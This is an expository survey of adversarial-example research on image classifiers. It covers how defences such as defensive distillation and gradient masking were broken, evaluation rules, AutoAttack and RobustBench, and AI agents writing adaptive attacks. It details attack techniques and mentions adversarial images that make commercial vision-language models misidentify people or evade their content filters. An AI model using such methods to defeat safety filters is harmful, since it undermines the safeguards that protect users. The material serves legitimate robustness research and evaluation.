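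Wagner's career and his 2002 paper are the evidence that cryptanalysis directly influenced the field. Other writers have only noted a resemblance. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier wrote in *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* that the field reminded him of cryptanalysis in the 1990s, because so little was known that newcomers could find plenty to publish. Carlini (2019), in *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*, compared the field to cryptography before the 1940s, when Claude Shannon gave cryptography a mathematical theory.

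Neural networks are also easier to attack than software in one important respect. Carlini points out in a talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, that nobody can run gradient descent on a compiled program to find its bugs, so people have to hunt for them one by one. Gradient descent, which is used to train neural networks, can also find their errors. The designers of the defences below could use it too, which makes their failures harder to excuse.

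### Defensive distillation

Distillation normally trains a small network to imitate a large one. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, used it to train a second network of the same size as the first. Their method depends on the softmax, the last step of a classifier, which turns the logits *Z* into probabilities:

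$$p_i=\frac{e^{Z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{Z_j/T}}$$

The temperature *T* is normally 1, and a higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. The designer trains the first network at a high temperature, such as 100, and records the probabilities it gives each training image. The network might give a handwritten 7 an 80 per cent chance of being a 7 and a 20 per cent chance of being a 1. The second network learns from those probabilities at the same temperature. The designer then sets the temperature back to 1 before using the second network. Papernot and colleagues expected this to produce a smoother model, whose outputs would change less when the input changed slightly.

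In the reported results, distillation cut the success rate of an attack that changes a few pixels from 95.89 to 0.45 per cent on handwritten digits and from 87.89 to 5.11 per cent on CIFAR-10. The gradients the attack relied on shrank by a factor of up to 10³⁰. In July 2016, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* reported that the defence also stopped the fast gradient sign method.

The same month, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) instead attributed the small gradients to large logits. Training at a temperature of 100 divides the logits by 100, so the network compensates by learning logits about 100 times larger. The average sum of their absolute values rose from 5.8 to 482. The logits stay that large when the temperature is set back to 1.

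Suppose an ordinary network has two classes, and the correct one's logit leads by 5. The wrong class then has a probability of 0.7 per cent, and the loss has a usable gradient. In the distilled network the lead is about 500, which gives the wrong class a probability of about 10⁻²¹⁷. The computer's 32-bit arithmetic rounds this to zero, and the gradient becomes zero as well, so an attack that starts from the probabilities has no direction to follow. The correct class is still no harder to overtake, because the same change to the image now moves the logits 100 times as far.

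An attacker can undo the effect of defensive distillation by dividing the logits by 100 before the softmax. With that correction and two smaller ones, Carlini and Wagner's attack produced the chosen wrong label for 96.4 per cent of digits, changing an average of 36 pixels. On an ordinary network, it succeeded 86 per cent of the time and changed an average of 45 pixels. They cautioned that the comparison was not entirely fair, because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks.

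In August 2016 Carlini and Wagner published the stronger attacks described in the previous section, which work on the logits directly. These succeeded on every image they tried, with or without distillation. They called the defence's remaining value marginal. That is fair for the digits, where distillation raised the average L2 change needed for a random target from 1.76 to 2.2, but on CIFAR-10 it nearly doubled the change, from 0.33 to 0.60. They could not explain why dividing the logits by the temperature did not make the fast gradient sign method work against the defence.

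Two of the defence's inventors, Papernot and McDaniel, agreed in *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) that their method masked gradients and that adversarial examples made on an undefended surrogate also fooled it. Their revised version drops the high temperature and adds an extra class for suspicious inputs. To decide how suspicious a training image is, the designer runs the first network on it 20 times, switching off random units each time, and measures how much the logits vary.

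On digits, the revised network's ordinary accuracy was 97.28 per cent, compared with 98.41 per cent without the defence. It corrected or rejected a large share of the adversarial examples from two older attacks when the L2 change was below 4. An attack of Carlini and Wagner's type still worked at a range of settings. Adversarial examples from surrogate models did about as well as direct attacks, which suggests that the new version masked gradients less. Papernot and McDaniel called the evaluation preliminary.

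### Ten detectors and nine conference papers

Other researchers tried to detect and reject adversarial examples rather than classify them correctly. Some detectors looked for unusual values inside the network. *Adversarial Examples are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) showed that ten published detection methods could be bypassed. An attacker who knows how a detector works can add its score to the attack's loss and search for an input that fools both the detector and the classifier.

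An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence it targets. *On Adaptive Attacks* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that designers had tested hardly any of the defences examined in 2017 against adaptive attacks, and about a third of those examined in 2018.

The 2018 figure comes from *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, in which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined defence papers accepted that year by the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. In their conference slides, they counted 13 such papers, nine of which claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven of the nine relied on masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and the other partly, while staying within each paper's threat model.

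"Completely" is approximate, since two of the six defences kept 5 and 9 per cent accuracy. The two defences that did not mask gradients both used forms of adversarial training, and the attacks did not disprove their claims. The sample is also better than a collection of easy targets would be, because it includes every eligible paper from one conference.

### Three kinds of masking and how to get around them

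Masking can arise by accident. *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* describes a weak form of adversarial training in which the network learns a gradient that points the wrong way close to each image, but changes nothing further out. Athalye and colleagues focused mainly on masking that a defence's design makes unavoidable. They called this "obfuscated gradients" and divided it into three kinds.

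**Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong because the defence includes a step with no useful slope. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before classifying the image. A pixel at 0.47 becomes 0.5, and so does a pixel at 0.48, so a tiny change has no effect and the slope is zero. The remedy is to run the real defence when computing the model's answer, but to pretend when computing the gradient that the rounding step isn't there. If *g* is the rounding step and *f* the classifier, the attacker uses

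$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat{x}}\approx\nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

If this gradient favours a darker pixel, the attacker keeps lowering the value from 0.47. The classifier's score stays the same until the value drops below 0.45, when the rounded value jumps to 0.4 and the score changes. For steps that alter the image more drastically, the attacker substitutes a smooth function that roughly matches the step. Athalye and colleagues named the method backward pass differentiable approximation. The individual gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more iterations. Attacks that also used the smooth substitute when computing the model's answer worked much less well, or not at all.

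**Stochastic gradients** vary because the defence makes random choices. One of the nine defences resized each image at random and placed it at a random position on a larger background. A gradient for one size and position may be useless for another. The attacker therefore averages the gradient over many random draws, using expectation over transformation, the method behind the 3D-printed turtle. The defence's designers had dismissed an attack over many random patterns as "computationally impossible". The averaging attack reduced accuracy from 32.8 per cent to zero, even when Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model was wrong ten times out of ten.

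Another defence randomly switched off units inside the network, but averaging ten gradients at each step of the attack was enough to defeat it. In both cases, the attacker knew the distribution of the random numbers but not their values. A defender can legitimately keep fresh random numbers secret, but this protects the model only if the attacker needs to know them.

**Vanishing and exploding gradients** come from defences that process an image through a long series of steps. The gradient of the whole series is the product of the steps' gradients. With 100 steps, the product is about 10⁻³⁰ if each step halves the slope and about 4 × 10¹⁷ if each multiplies it by 1.5, and neither value is usable. These defences often "purify" an image by moving it towards images to which a generative model (a network trained to produce realistic images) assigns high probability.

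The remedy is to search only among images that the purifying step *g* would leave unchanged. The attacker writes the image as *x* = *h*(*z*), where *h* is a function with usable gradients and *g*(*h*(*z*)) = *h*(*z*) for every *z*, and adjusts *z*. For Defense-GAN, the one defence that the researchers broke only partly, *h* can be the generative model itself. They found adversarial digits among the images this model could produce. A perfect purifying step would have left these digits unchanged, but the real one altered them, so the researchers fell back on the substitute-gradient method, which succeeded 45 per cent of the time. They used the same method against PixelDefend, another purifying defence.

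The table compares four of the defences with what their designers had reported. The tasks and budgets differ, so the rows are not comparable with one another.

| Defence | Accuracy under the designers' attacks | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, without adversarial training | 50% | 0% |
| Rebuilding images, for instance from patches of clean ones | Over 60% | 0% |
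| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | 46% | 9% |

### Thermometer encoding: from 80 to 30 per cent

Buckman, Roy and colleagues, including Ian Goodfellow, designed thermometer encoding to break up the linear behaviour that Goodfellow had blamed for adversarial examples. The defence replaces each pixel value with a row of ones followed by zeros, where the ones show which levels the value has passed, like the liquid in a thermometer. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the value to 0.69 leaves the code unchanged, but raising it to 0.71 turns the seventh digit into a one.

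Ordinary gradient descent cannot work through these jumps, so the designers wrote a special attack for encoded images and used it for adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, with an L-infinity budget of 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, the combined defence kept 80 per cent accuracy against this attack. Athalye and colleagues reproduced that figure.

The designers' own black-box test showed that the white-box attack had missed errors an attacker could find without looking at the model. Adversarial examples made on a different network, which had adversarial training but no encoding, reduced accuracy to 67 per cent. An attacker with full knowledge of the encoded model could use the same examples, so that model's robust accuracy could not be above 67 per cent.

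Athalye and colleagues then replaced each jump with a gradual ramp that begins once the pixel passes the threshold. They used the ramps only to compute gradients and kept the original encoding for the model's predictions. Accuracy fell to 30 per cent. Without adversarial training, the encoded network's accuracy was 1 per cent at about half the budget and zero at the full budget.

Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, without the encoding, kept 47 per cent accuracy at the same budget, so adding the encoding had made the network less robust. Athalye and colleagues attributed this to training on the special attack, which was too weak to prepare the network for a stronger one. The 30 per cent accuracy with the encoding is only an upper limit on the true robust accuracy.

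### Thirteen more defences in 2020

By 2020, nearly all new defences came with some kind of adaptive attack. Tramèr, Carlini, Wieland Brendel and Aleksander Mądry spent two months on thirteen of these defences and broke all of them. Carlini (2020) wrote in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* that he had expected clear improvement.

Ten of the thirteen papers had tried an adaptive attack, but their attacks were too weak. The other three had not tried one. Many of the defences made gradient descent difficult, as the ICLR defences had, even though their designers knew about masking and argued at length that it did not explain their results. Knowing about the problem was therefore not enough to avoid it. The team had picked defences that looked interesting, so the failure of all thirteen can't be used to estimate the failure rate for the whole field.

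Some later breaks took very little work. In September 2020, Carlini recorded his screen while he spent about two and a half hours breaking a defence due to appear at a major security conference. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, he demonstrated an attack on a defence from another top conference. The model was 92 per cent accurate on ordinary images, and on a small sample the designers' own attack raised its accuracy to 100 per cent. Carlini reversed the attack's direction by changing one character in the code, and accuracy fell to 5 per cent.

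Old attacks also still work. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) ran plain PGD on publicly available image models and sent the resulting images to commercial systems that answer questions about pictures, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Success rates ranged from 22 to 100 per cent across six models in tests of whether the images could make the systems misidentify people or could evade content filters.

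### The defenders' side

Some designers replied that they had meant to make a weaker claim than the one the attackers tested. One of the six "completely" broken ICLR papers described a way to measure how an input relates to its neighbours. The measure's designers told Athalye and colleagues that they had not intended it as a defence, though the paper presented it as a robust way to detect adversarial examples. The patch-based method's designers said it might do better against an attacker who did not know exactly how it rebuilt images. That may be true, but it assumes a different threat model from the white-box one.

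Partial defences that make attacks harder are easier to justify. Software security depends on them. Operating systems use several protections against memory corruption that attackers can sometimes get around. In *Control-Flow Bending*, adding a check that each function returns to the place that called it stopped attackers from running arbitrary code in three of six programs. Athalye and colleagues rejected computing time as a measure of robustness, arguing that a model is no more robust if an adversarial example takes ten seconds to compute instead of one. This is right for a white-box attacker with a computer and a few hours to spare, but it is less convincing where each attempt costs money or risks detection, as it does for someone querying a commercial service.

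Carlini thinks that conferences have discouraged modest claims. He wrote in 2020 that reviewers tended to reject defences that worked only under a restricted threat model, and to prefer papers that claimed high accuracy under every threat model but were "just incorrect and broken". Reviewers with relevant experience were also scarce, since each of the main machine-learning conferences received 50 to 100 defence papers. A researcher who has spent six months on a defence also has little reason to spend another month breaking it, because a broken defence is hard to publish.

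The standard for success was low. In a 2019 talk, Carlini compared it with the standards in other fields, crediting David Evans for the comparison. Cryptographers aim to limit an attacker's chance of success to 2⁻¹²⁸ and consider a system broken at 2⁻¹²⁷. For computer systems security, he gave corresponding figures of 2⁻³² and 2⁻²⁰. In machine learning, a defence was considered successful if attacks worked half the time and broken if they always worked.

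A more personal complaint is that people who write attack papers enjoy breaking things and care little about protecting anyone. Carlini attributes this view to Ben Zhao, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago whose group had published several defences that Carlini broke. One was Glaze, which adds adversarial noise to artists' pictures to stop others from training image generators on them. Carlini agreed that he attacks systems mainly because he likes puzzles, and that attacking may well be easier than defending, but he argued that someone has to show what is broken and few others wanted to do it. By his count, he had co-authored more attacks on defences against adversarial examples than everyone else combined.

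He also defended publishing the Glaze attack without waiting for a fix. Artists cannot update pictures that other people have downloaded, so a later version of Glaze would not protect those pictures, and delay would lead more artists to rely on the flawed version. That argument is strongest if somebody else would soon have found the attack. If not, publishing it exposed pictures that might have stayed protected longer.

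Breaking defences did not always bring easy rewards either. The first conference to receive Carlini and Wagner's 2016 attack paper rejected it, and the reviewers complained that it had "no real insights". The paper later won a best student paper award at another conference, and by 2022 it was the sixth most cited paper ever from a computer security conference. Carlini attributed most of its success to luck and timing.

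## What counts as a sound test of a defence?

Most designers of the broken defences had correctly reported that their attacks failed. But a failed attack shows only that one method of searching for errors did not find any.

If an attack fools a model on 40 of 100 images, the model's robust accuracy is at most 60 per cent, and a better attack might show that it is much lower. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) contrasted this with ordinary testing in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*. A random sample of test images can make a model look slightly better or worse than it is, and a larger sample reduces the error. A weak attack always makes the model look more robust than it is, and running it on more images doesn't correct this.

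They called the size of this error the model's obscurity to an attack *f*:

$$\text{Obscurity}(\theta,f)=L(\theta)-\hat L(\theta,f)$$

Here *L* is the average loss under the worst allowed change to each image, and *L̂* is the average loss that the attack achieves. Nobody can calculate *L* for a large network, but a stronger attack gives a lower bound on the obscurity. One defence, which removes noise from photographs before classifying them, had kept 75 per cent accuracy in its original evaluation. A stronger attack reduced this to zero, so all 75 points had come from the weakness of the first attack. Four of the five defences in the main comparison fell below 10 per cent. The fifth, adversarial training, was shown only to have robust accuracy below the 47 per cent already reported.

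Uesato and colleagues suggested asking whether a test would find adversarial examples if any existed. Many tests would miss them. Designers often computed adversarial examples on the undefended network and tried them on the defended one, which can pass because it has different weaknesses. One model lost almost no accuracy in such a test, although its true robust accuracy was zero.

Several attacks together give a tighter limit than any one of them, provided that the tester combines them image by image. Suppose one attack fools a model on images 1 to 40 out of 100, and another on images 31 to 70. Each attack alone leaves 60 per cent accuracy. Together they prove errors on 70 images, so robust accuracy is at most 30 per cent. If *f*(*a*(*x*)) is 1 when the model is still right about image *x* after attack *a*, and 0 otherwise, then

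$$\underset{x}{\text{mean}}\;\min_{a} f(a(x))\;\le\;\min_{a}\;\underset{x}{\text{mean}}\; f(a(x))$$

The left side is the figure to report.

### The rules of 2019

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini and colleagues turned the mistakes they had seen in defence papers into rules. Designers should state a threat model precise enough to test, and attackers should keep to it. If designers claim that a defence resists L2 changes of up to 1.5, an attack with a small L-infinity distance but an L2 distance above 1.5 may show that the defence is of limited use, though it does not disprove the claim.

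Designers should also assume that the attacker knows about the defence. Carlini and Wagner's 2017 paper on detectors included an attacker who did not, but only to show that some detectors failed even then. They later regretted not making that purpose clear, and asked other researchers to stop citing the paper to justify such a weak threat model.

The most important rule is to attack the defence adaptively. Athalye and colleagues add that testers must construct the attack after the defence is complete, and construct a new one if the defence later changes. Running published attacks with their default settings is not enough, because their inventors could tune them only against earlier defences. Carlini and colleagues advise designers to work out why existing attacks might fail on the new defence, and then try as hard as they can to overcome that obstacle.

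They also want designers to publish their code and trained models. When Athalye and colleagues attacked the ICLR defences, rebuilding the defences took five times as long as evaluating them.

### Checking the attack

An adaptive attack can still fail because of a programming error or a badly chosen setting. Many of the checks in the 2019 guide therefore test the attack rather than the defence, by looking for results that a properly working attack should not produce.

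| Warning sign | Why it is suspicious | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| A black-box attack beats a white-box attack | A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can | Masked gradients |
| Many small steps work less well than one signed step | Repeated steps make for a stronger attack | Wrong step size or a coding error |
| A larger budget lowers the success rate | The larger budget allows every change that the smaller one did | A faulty attack |
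| An unlimited budget does not reach 100 per cent success | The attacker could replace the whole image | A faulty attack |
| Random noise fools the model where the attack did not | A guided search should beat chance | A weak attack |
| Doubling the number of steps raises the success rate | A finished search has little left to gain | Too few steps |
| The attack fails even after the tester fixes the defence's random choices | Randomness can no longer be the obstacle | A faulty attack |
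| The attack fails on a copy without the defence | Nothing in the copy should protect it | Some other part of the model blocks the attack |

Some accuracy figures are impossible for any defence. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an L-infinity budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every image into the same plain grey, so no model can do better than guessing. If a paper reports higher accuracy at that budget, its attack is faulty. For this reason, Carlini and colleagues ask for a curve of accuracy against budget, extended until accuracy reaches zero.

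The number of steps matters because a real attacker who can compute 100 steps can almost always compute 1,000. On CIFAR-10 or ImageNet photographs, with a budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale and steps of 1, white-box attacks usually finish within 100 to 1,000 steps. One group of researchers needed a million white-box steps in some cases, and black-box attacks can need more than 100,000 queries.

Comparison with black-box attacks is the main check for masked gradients, but a defence can also disrupt black-box attacks. Randomised models often do, because they may give different answers for the same image. The guide warns that a defence may pass every check and still be useless, and the first item on its checklist tells readers not to follow the list mindlessly. Some of the strongest defences, including Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, did not meet every recommendation.

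### AutoAttack

Following the guide takes skill and time. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, observed that even designers who tried to follow it could get a misleading result. Their test, AutoAttack, combines four attacks and is designed to need no tuning.

The first is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. It starts with steps of twice the budget, enough to cross the whole allowed region, and checks progress at set points, the first after 22 of its 100 steps. If fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and returns to the best input found so far.

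The second attack uses the same search with a different loss. The usual training loss can fail when the logits are very large, as it did against defensive distillation. Croce and Hein replaced it with a ratio:

$$\text{DLR}(x,y)=-\frac{Z_y-\max_{i\ne y}Z_i}{Z_{(1)}-Z_{(3)}}$$

*Z<sub>y</sub>* is the correct class's logit, and *Z*<sub>(1)</sub> and *Z*<sub>(3)</sub> are the highest and third-highest logits. If the correct class has a logit of 20 and the next two have 15 and 5, the loss is −5/15, or about −0.33. Multiplying all the logits by 100 leaves the loss unchanged, so a defence can't hide its gradients by scaling its logits. AutoAttack uses a variant that targets each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn.

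The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that produces an error, treating the boundary between two classes as flat near the current input. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It makes random changes to square patches of the image and keeps those that bring the model closer to an error, for up to 5,000 queries. Each attack runs only on the images for which the earlier attacks failed to fool the model.

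The four attacks fail on different models. One CIFAR-10 network kept 89 per cent accuracy against the first attack, 36 per cent against Square Attack and 0 per cent against the second attack. Its designers had reported 31 per cent accuracy under attack. On handwritten digits, Square Attack was usually the strongest of the four.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models without random components, taken from recent defence papers. For all but one, it found lower robust accuracy than the designers had reported, and the exception differed by only 0.03 percentage points. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. The results are strong evidence that many designers had tested too weakly, because the researchers used the same settings throughout and did not adapt the attack to any defence. For one digit classifier, a mathematical proof guaranteed robust accuracy of at least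 93.32 per cent. AutoAttack showed that it was at most 93.96 per cent, so the attack had missed very little in this case.

Croce and Hein did not present AutoAttack as the strongest possible attack. They recommended it as the minimum test for any new defence.

### RobustBench

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack. An earlier site, RobustML, had relied entirely on volunteers to attack the listed defences, and too few did. RobustBench's organisers run the same attacks on every entry themselves, using fixed perturbation budgets such as an L-infinity distance of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

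The leaderboard's rules exclude three kinds of model that standard attacks cannot test reliably. The first is models whose gradients are generally zero, such as those that round their inputs. The second is models that make random choices, because their answers vary from run to run, which also makes robust accuracy harder to define. The third is models that solve an optimisation problem for each input, because computing gradients through that process is very difficult or takes a lot of computation. The organisers acknowledged that these rules could bias the leaderboard, since randomness, for example, can help to make a model robust, but they preferred reliable figures to a longer list of models.

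An entry also needs a public paper and a copy of the trained model, though the designers may share the model privately. The organisers can provisionally list a model using the designers' own AutoAttack results, which they mark as unverified. If somebody finds a stronger attack on a listed model, the leaderboard shows the lower accuracy beside the AutoAttack figure.

This made defences comparable. Before, a designer could report a higher figure than a rival by using a weaker attack. Croce and Hein found that several defences with claimed record robustness were much less robust than Mądry and colleagues' older method. *VanillaBench* (2026) still describes RobustBench as the most widely used standard benchmark for adversarial robustness. But RobustBench lists only defended models, so readers cannot see how much ordinary accuracy each defence gives up. *VanillaBench* adds a comparison with undefended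 models.

### Where a fixed attack falls short

AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of one model that met all three of RobustBench's restrictions. The model's designers had reported 52.4 per cent robust accuracy, and AutoAttack lowered this to 18.5 per cent. Croce and colleagues noticed that Square Attack had done much better on the model than the gradient attacks, which is the first warning sign in the table above. They reran Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one, and accuracy fell to 7.4 per cent. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points beyond the gradient attacks. The warning means that an adaptive attack may be necessary, but someone still has to design it.

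Designers can also adjust a defence until a fixed attack such as AutoAttack fails, perhaps without realising that they have stopped only the particular searches it runs. An adaptive attacker studies the finished defence and chooses a search to suit it. When Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences in 2020, they could reuse some of their strategies, but no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen.

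Testing at a single fixed budget is also a problem, because the ranking of defences depends on the budget. When Scionis and colleagues varied the L2 budget on CIFAR-10, 17 defences moved by at least five places. On ImageNet, all ten models moved by at least two places when the L-infinity budget changed. They propose ranking each defence by how far it falls short of the best model at every budget. This avoids the arbitrary choice of one budget, but the ranking still depends on which attacks the testers run.

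Privacy researchers have repeated the mistake of relying on a fixed attack when testing defences against model inversion, the reconstruction of training faces that Torp and colleagues had studied. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (Smith, Torp and Breuer, 2026) found that designers often tested a defence against one published attack with its original settings, even when the defence changed the gradients that the attack needed.

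They made two simple changes to that attack, replacing its loss function and multiplying its step size by ten. On one collection of celebrity faces, the share of reconstructions that a separate network matched to the right person rose by a factor of 1.16 to 6.59, depending on the model. The largest increases were among the defences with the strongest claims. The share rose from 10.5 to 69.2 per cent with the NegLS defence, and from 40.1 to 87.3 per cent with Trap-MID. It also rose for undefended networks, so the standard attack had been too weak in general, not only against the defences.

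The result also depended on which network judged the reconstructions. For one adversarially trained target, the usual judge matched 43 per cent of the faces, whereas an adversarially trained judge matched 90 per cent of the same images. Smith and colleagues do not treat either judge as correct.

The weak tests had also obscured a scientific result. Torp and colleagues had fitted their link between robust accuracy and reconstruction to only three defences. The fit, where 1 is perfect, was 0.95 for those three and 0.32 for a wider set under the standard attack. With adaptive attacks and the robust judge, the fit for the wider set rose to 0.74, so its earlier poor fit was partly due to attacks that had failed.

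### Can AI agents write adaptive attacks?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". They were right about any fixed program, but a language model can read a defence's code and write an attack for it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested how well AI agents could do this.

They started with 612,495 research papers and narrowed them to 211 that described distinct defences for image classifiers and came with code. Most of the code no longer ran, often because it depended on outdated software. The final collection contained 51 implementations from 46 papers. For comparison, they added 24 defences from a Google self-study course, where the teachers had rewritten published ideas as short, clear exercises.

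For each defence, an agent receives the code, a working version of the model, a budget and 1,000 images, and must return altered versions of the images. A program can score the results without human judgement by checking the budget and counting the model's errors. The researchers counted a defence as broken if its accuracy on the altered images was less than half its accuracy on the unaltered ones.

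General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. The researchers then built an agent that followed the steps a human attacker would take. Using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it got 31 of the 51 research defences to run in the required form and obtained gradients for 22 of them. A single signed gradient step worked on 13, and a full attack with many steps broke 11. Most failures therefore came before the attack, when the agent could not get unfamiliar code to run or find a way to compute gradients. When an attack failed because of masked gradients, it never found the remedy. None of the agents broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library.

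The later conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* reports higher scores.

| Agent | Course exercises broken | Research defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did almost as well as Opus 4 on the exercises but broke fewer than half as many research defences, so success on tidy code was a poor guide to success on real code. These scores are all from 2025, and AI agents have become much better at programming since then, so the scores do not show what agents can do at the end of 2026. The researchers warned against treating an agent's success as proof that the original defence was broken, because they had sometimes used simplified versions or poor settings. Some of the defences already had published attacks, which might have been in the models'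 training data, although giving an agent the relevant attack paper did not help much.

Even in 2025, running such an agent cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, depending on the model, so a designer could easily afford to run one before publishing. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents developed new white-box attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods, and the researchers called this a step towards fully automated adaptive testing. An agent's failure to break a defence would still prove no more than any other failed attack.

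### Mislabelled images as probes

Robust accuracy is an average over test images, so even a perfect attack on every one would not show how easily the weakest cases fail. Jung and Szyller (2026) try to create such cases deliberately in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*. Their canaries are training images with wrong labels, an idea they took from privacy audits.

The auditor first trains an ordinary reference model and looks for images near its decision boundary. For each image *x*, let *m*(*x*) be the correct class's lead over the runner-up in logits. The auditor estimates how small an attacker could make that lead within an L-infinity budget of ε:

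$$s(x)=m(x)-\varepsilon\lVert\nabla_x m(x)\rVert_1$$

The last term is the budget multiplied by the total size of the slopes. With a lead of 3, a total slope size of 120 and a budget of 8/255, the estimate is 3 − 3.76 = −0.76, so a small attack would probably flip the label. The auditor picks the images with the lowest estimates, relabels each as its runner-up class and trains the defended model with them in place of the originals. If the model learns a wrong label, the auditor searches for a small change to the image that makes the model predict the correct label.

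Jung and Szyller tried this on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, with canaries making up 1 per cent of the training images. An ordinary attack succeeded on 36.82 per cent of the images that the model classified correctly. With the same budget, the audit restored the original label for 91.10 per cent of the canaries that the model had learned. Standard robust accuracy hardly changed, so the canaries had not simply damaged the model.

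The two percentages measure different things. The auditor chose images close to the decision boundary and trained the model on false labels for them, while thousands of correctly labelled images worked against those labels, so it is not surprising that a small change restores the correct answer. An attacker who cannot alter the training data has no canaries to exploit, so the 91.10 per cent is not an estimate of how often a real evasion attack would succeed. It does show that a model with acceptable average performance can be very fragile at particular points.

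An audit can give a clearer result when the defence has a certificate. Jung and Szyller point out that a successful change to a canary within its guaranteed distance would refute the guarantee, whereas a low guaranteed distance alone would not.

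## Which defences have held up?

Two kinds of defence have held up. One is adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked inputs. Better attacks have lowered these models' accuracy under attack, but not to zero. The other is certified defence, which proves that no change within the budget alters the model's answer on a given input. No future attack can overturn a correct proof, but certified models have generally scored lower than adversarially trained ones at the same budget.

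### The inner attack and the outer update

Goodfellow and colleagues had trained networks on images altered by the signed step in 2014. Mądry and colleagues gave the method its usual form in 2017, as a search for the parameters *θ* that make the worst-case loss as small as possible:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

The maximum inside the brackets is an attack on one image. The minimum outside is training, on whatever images the attack produces. For their CIFAR-10 network, with a budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, the procedure was:

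1. Take a batch of training images and give each a random change within the budget.
2. Hold the parameters fixed and run seven steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), each moving every pixel value by 2 in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Hold the attacked images fixed and adjust the parameters slightly to lower the loss on them, keeping the original labels as the correct answers.
4. Repeat with the next batch. When an image comes round again, attack it afresh, because its old adversarial version may no longer fool the changed network.

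With seven attack steps for every update, training takes about eight times as much computation as usual.

Step 3 treats the worst change to an image as fixed, even though it depends on the parameters. Danskin's theorem, a result from optimisation, justifies this. Suppose an attacker can choose between two changes, one giving a loss of 2.0 and the other a loss of 1.5. After a small enough adjustment to the parameters, the first change still gives the higher loss, so the slope of the worst-case loss is the slope of the loss for that change.

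The theorem assumes a smooth loss and an exact maximum. Neither assumption holds for neural networks, but an approximate maximum is enough. If the attack searches only part of the allowed region, step 3 still follows the right slope for an attacker confined to that part, though the loss could be much higher elsewhere in the region. However, Mądry and colleagues found that PGD runs from different starting points end at very similar losses, so training against one of these maxima is about as demanding as training against another. In their experiments, the loss on attacked images fell steadily.

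The attack used in training has to be reasonably strong. When Mądry and colleagues trained with the single signed step at a large budget, the networks learned to handle the narrow set of images it produces, but they had no resistance to PGD and did poorly even on unaltered images. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a similar failure in language models trained to classify text. After adversarial training with a weak attack based on random tokens (the words and word fragments these models read), no model of any size met the target of keeping a stronger attack's success rate below 10 per cent.

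The network also has to be large, because separating the whole box of allowed changes around each training image can take a much more complicated boundary than separating the images alone. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, the networks put every image in the same class, even though they could learn the task with ordinary training.

Mądry and colleagues' larger adversarially trained networks kept 89.3 per cent accuracy on handwritten digits and 45.8 per cent on CIFAR-10 under the longest PGD runs. The ordinary digit network kept only 6.4 per cent against a single signed gradient step. Adversarial training reduced accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images from 95.2 to 87.3 per cent. Mądry's team called the CIFAR-10 result "still far from satisfactory" but hoped that robust networks were within reach.

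### What data and computation have bought

The most robust CIFAR-10 model on the RobustBench leaderboard keeps 75.28 per cent accuracy at a budget of 8/255, according to *VanillaBench*, which examined the leaderboard in July 2026. The best ImageNet entry keeps 62.12 per cent at 4/255. Both models date from 2024, and the leaderboard has no newer entries. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reported 71.0 per cent on ImageNet at the same budget for a model that is not on the leaderboard. That model reached 83.9 per cent on unaltered images, compared with 78.80 per cent for the leaderboard's best ImageNet entry.

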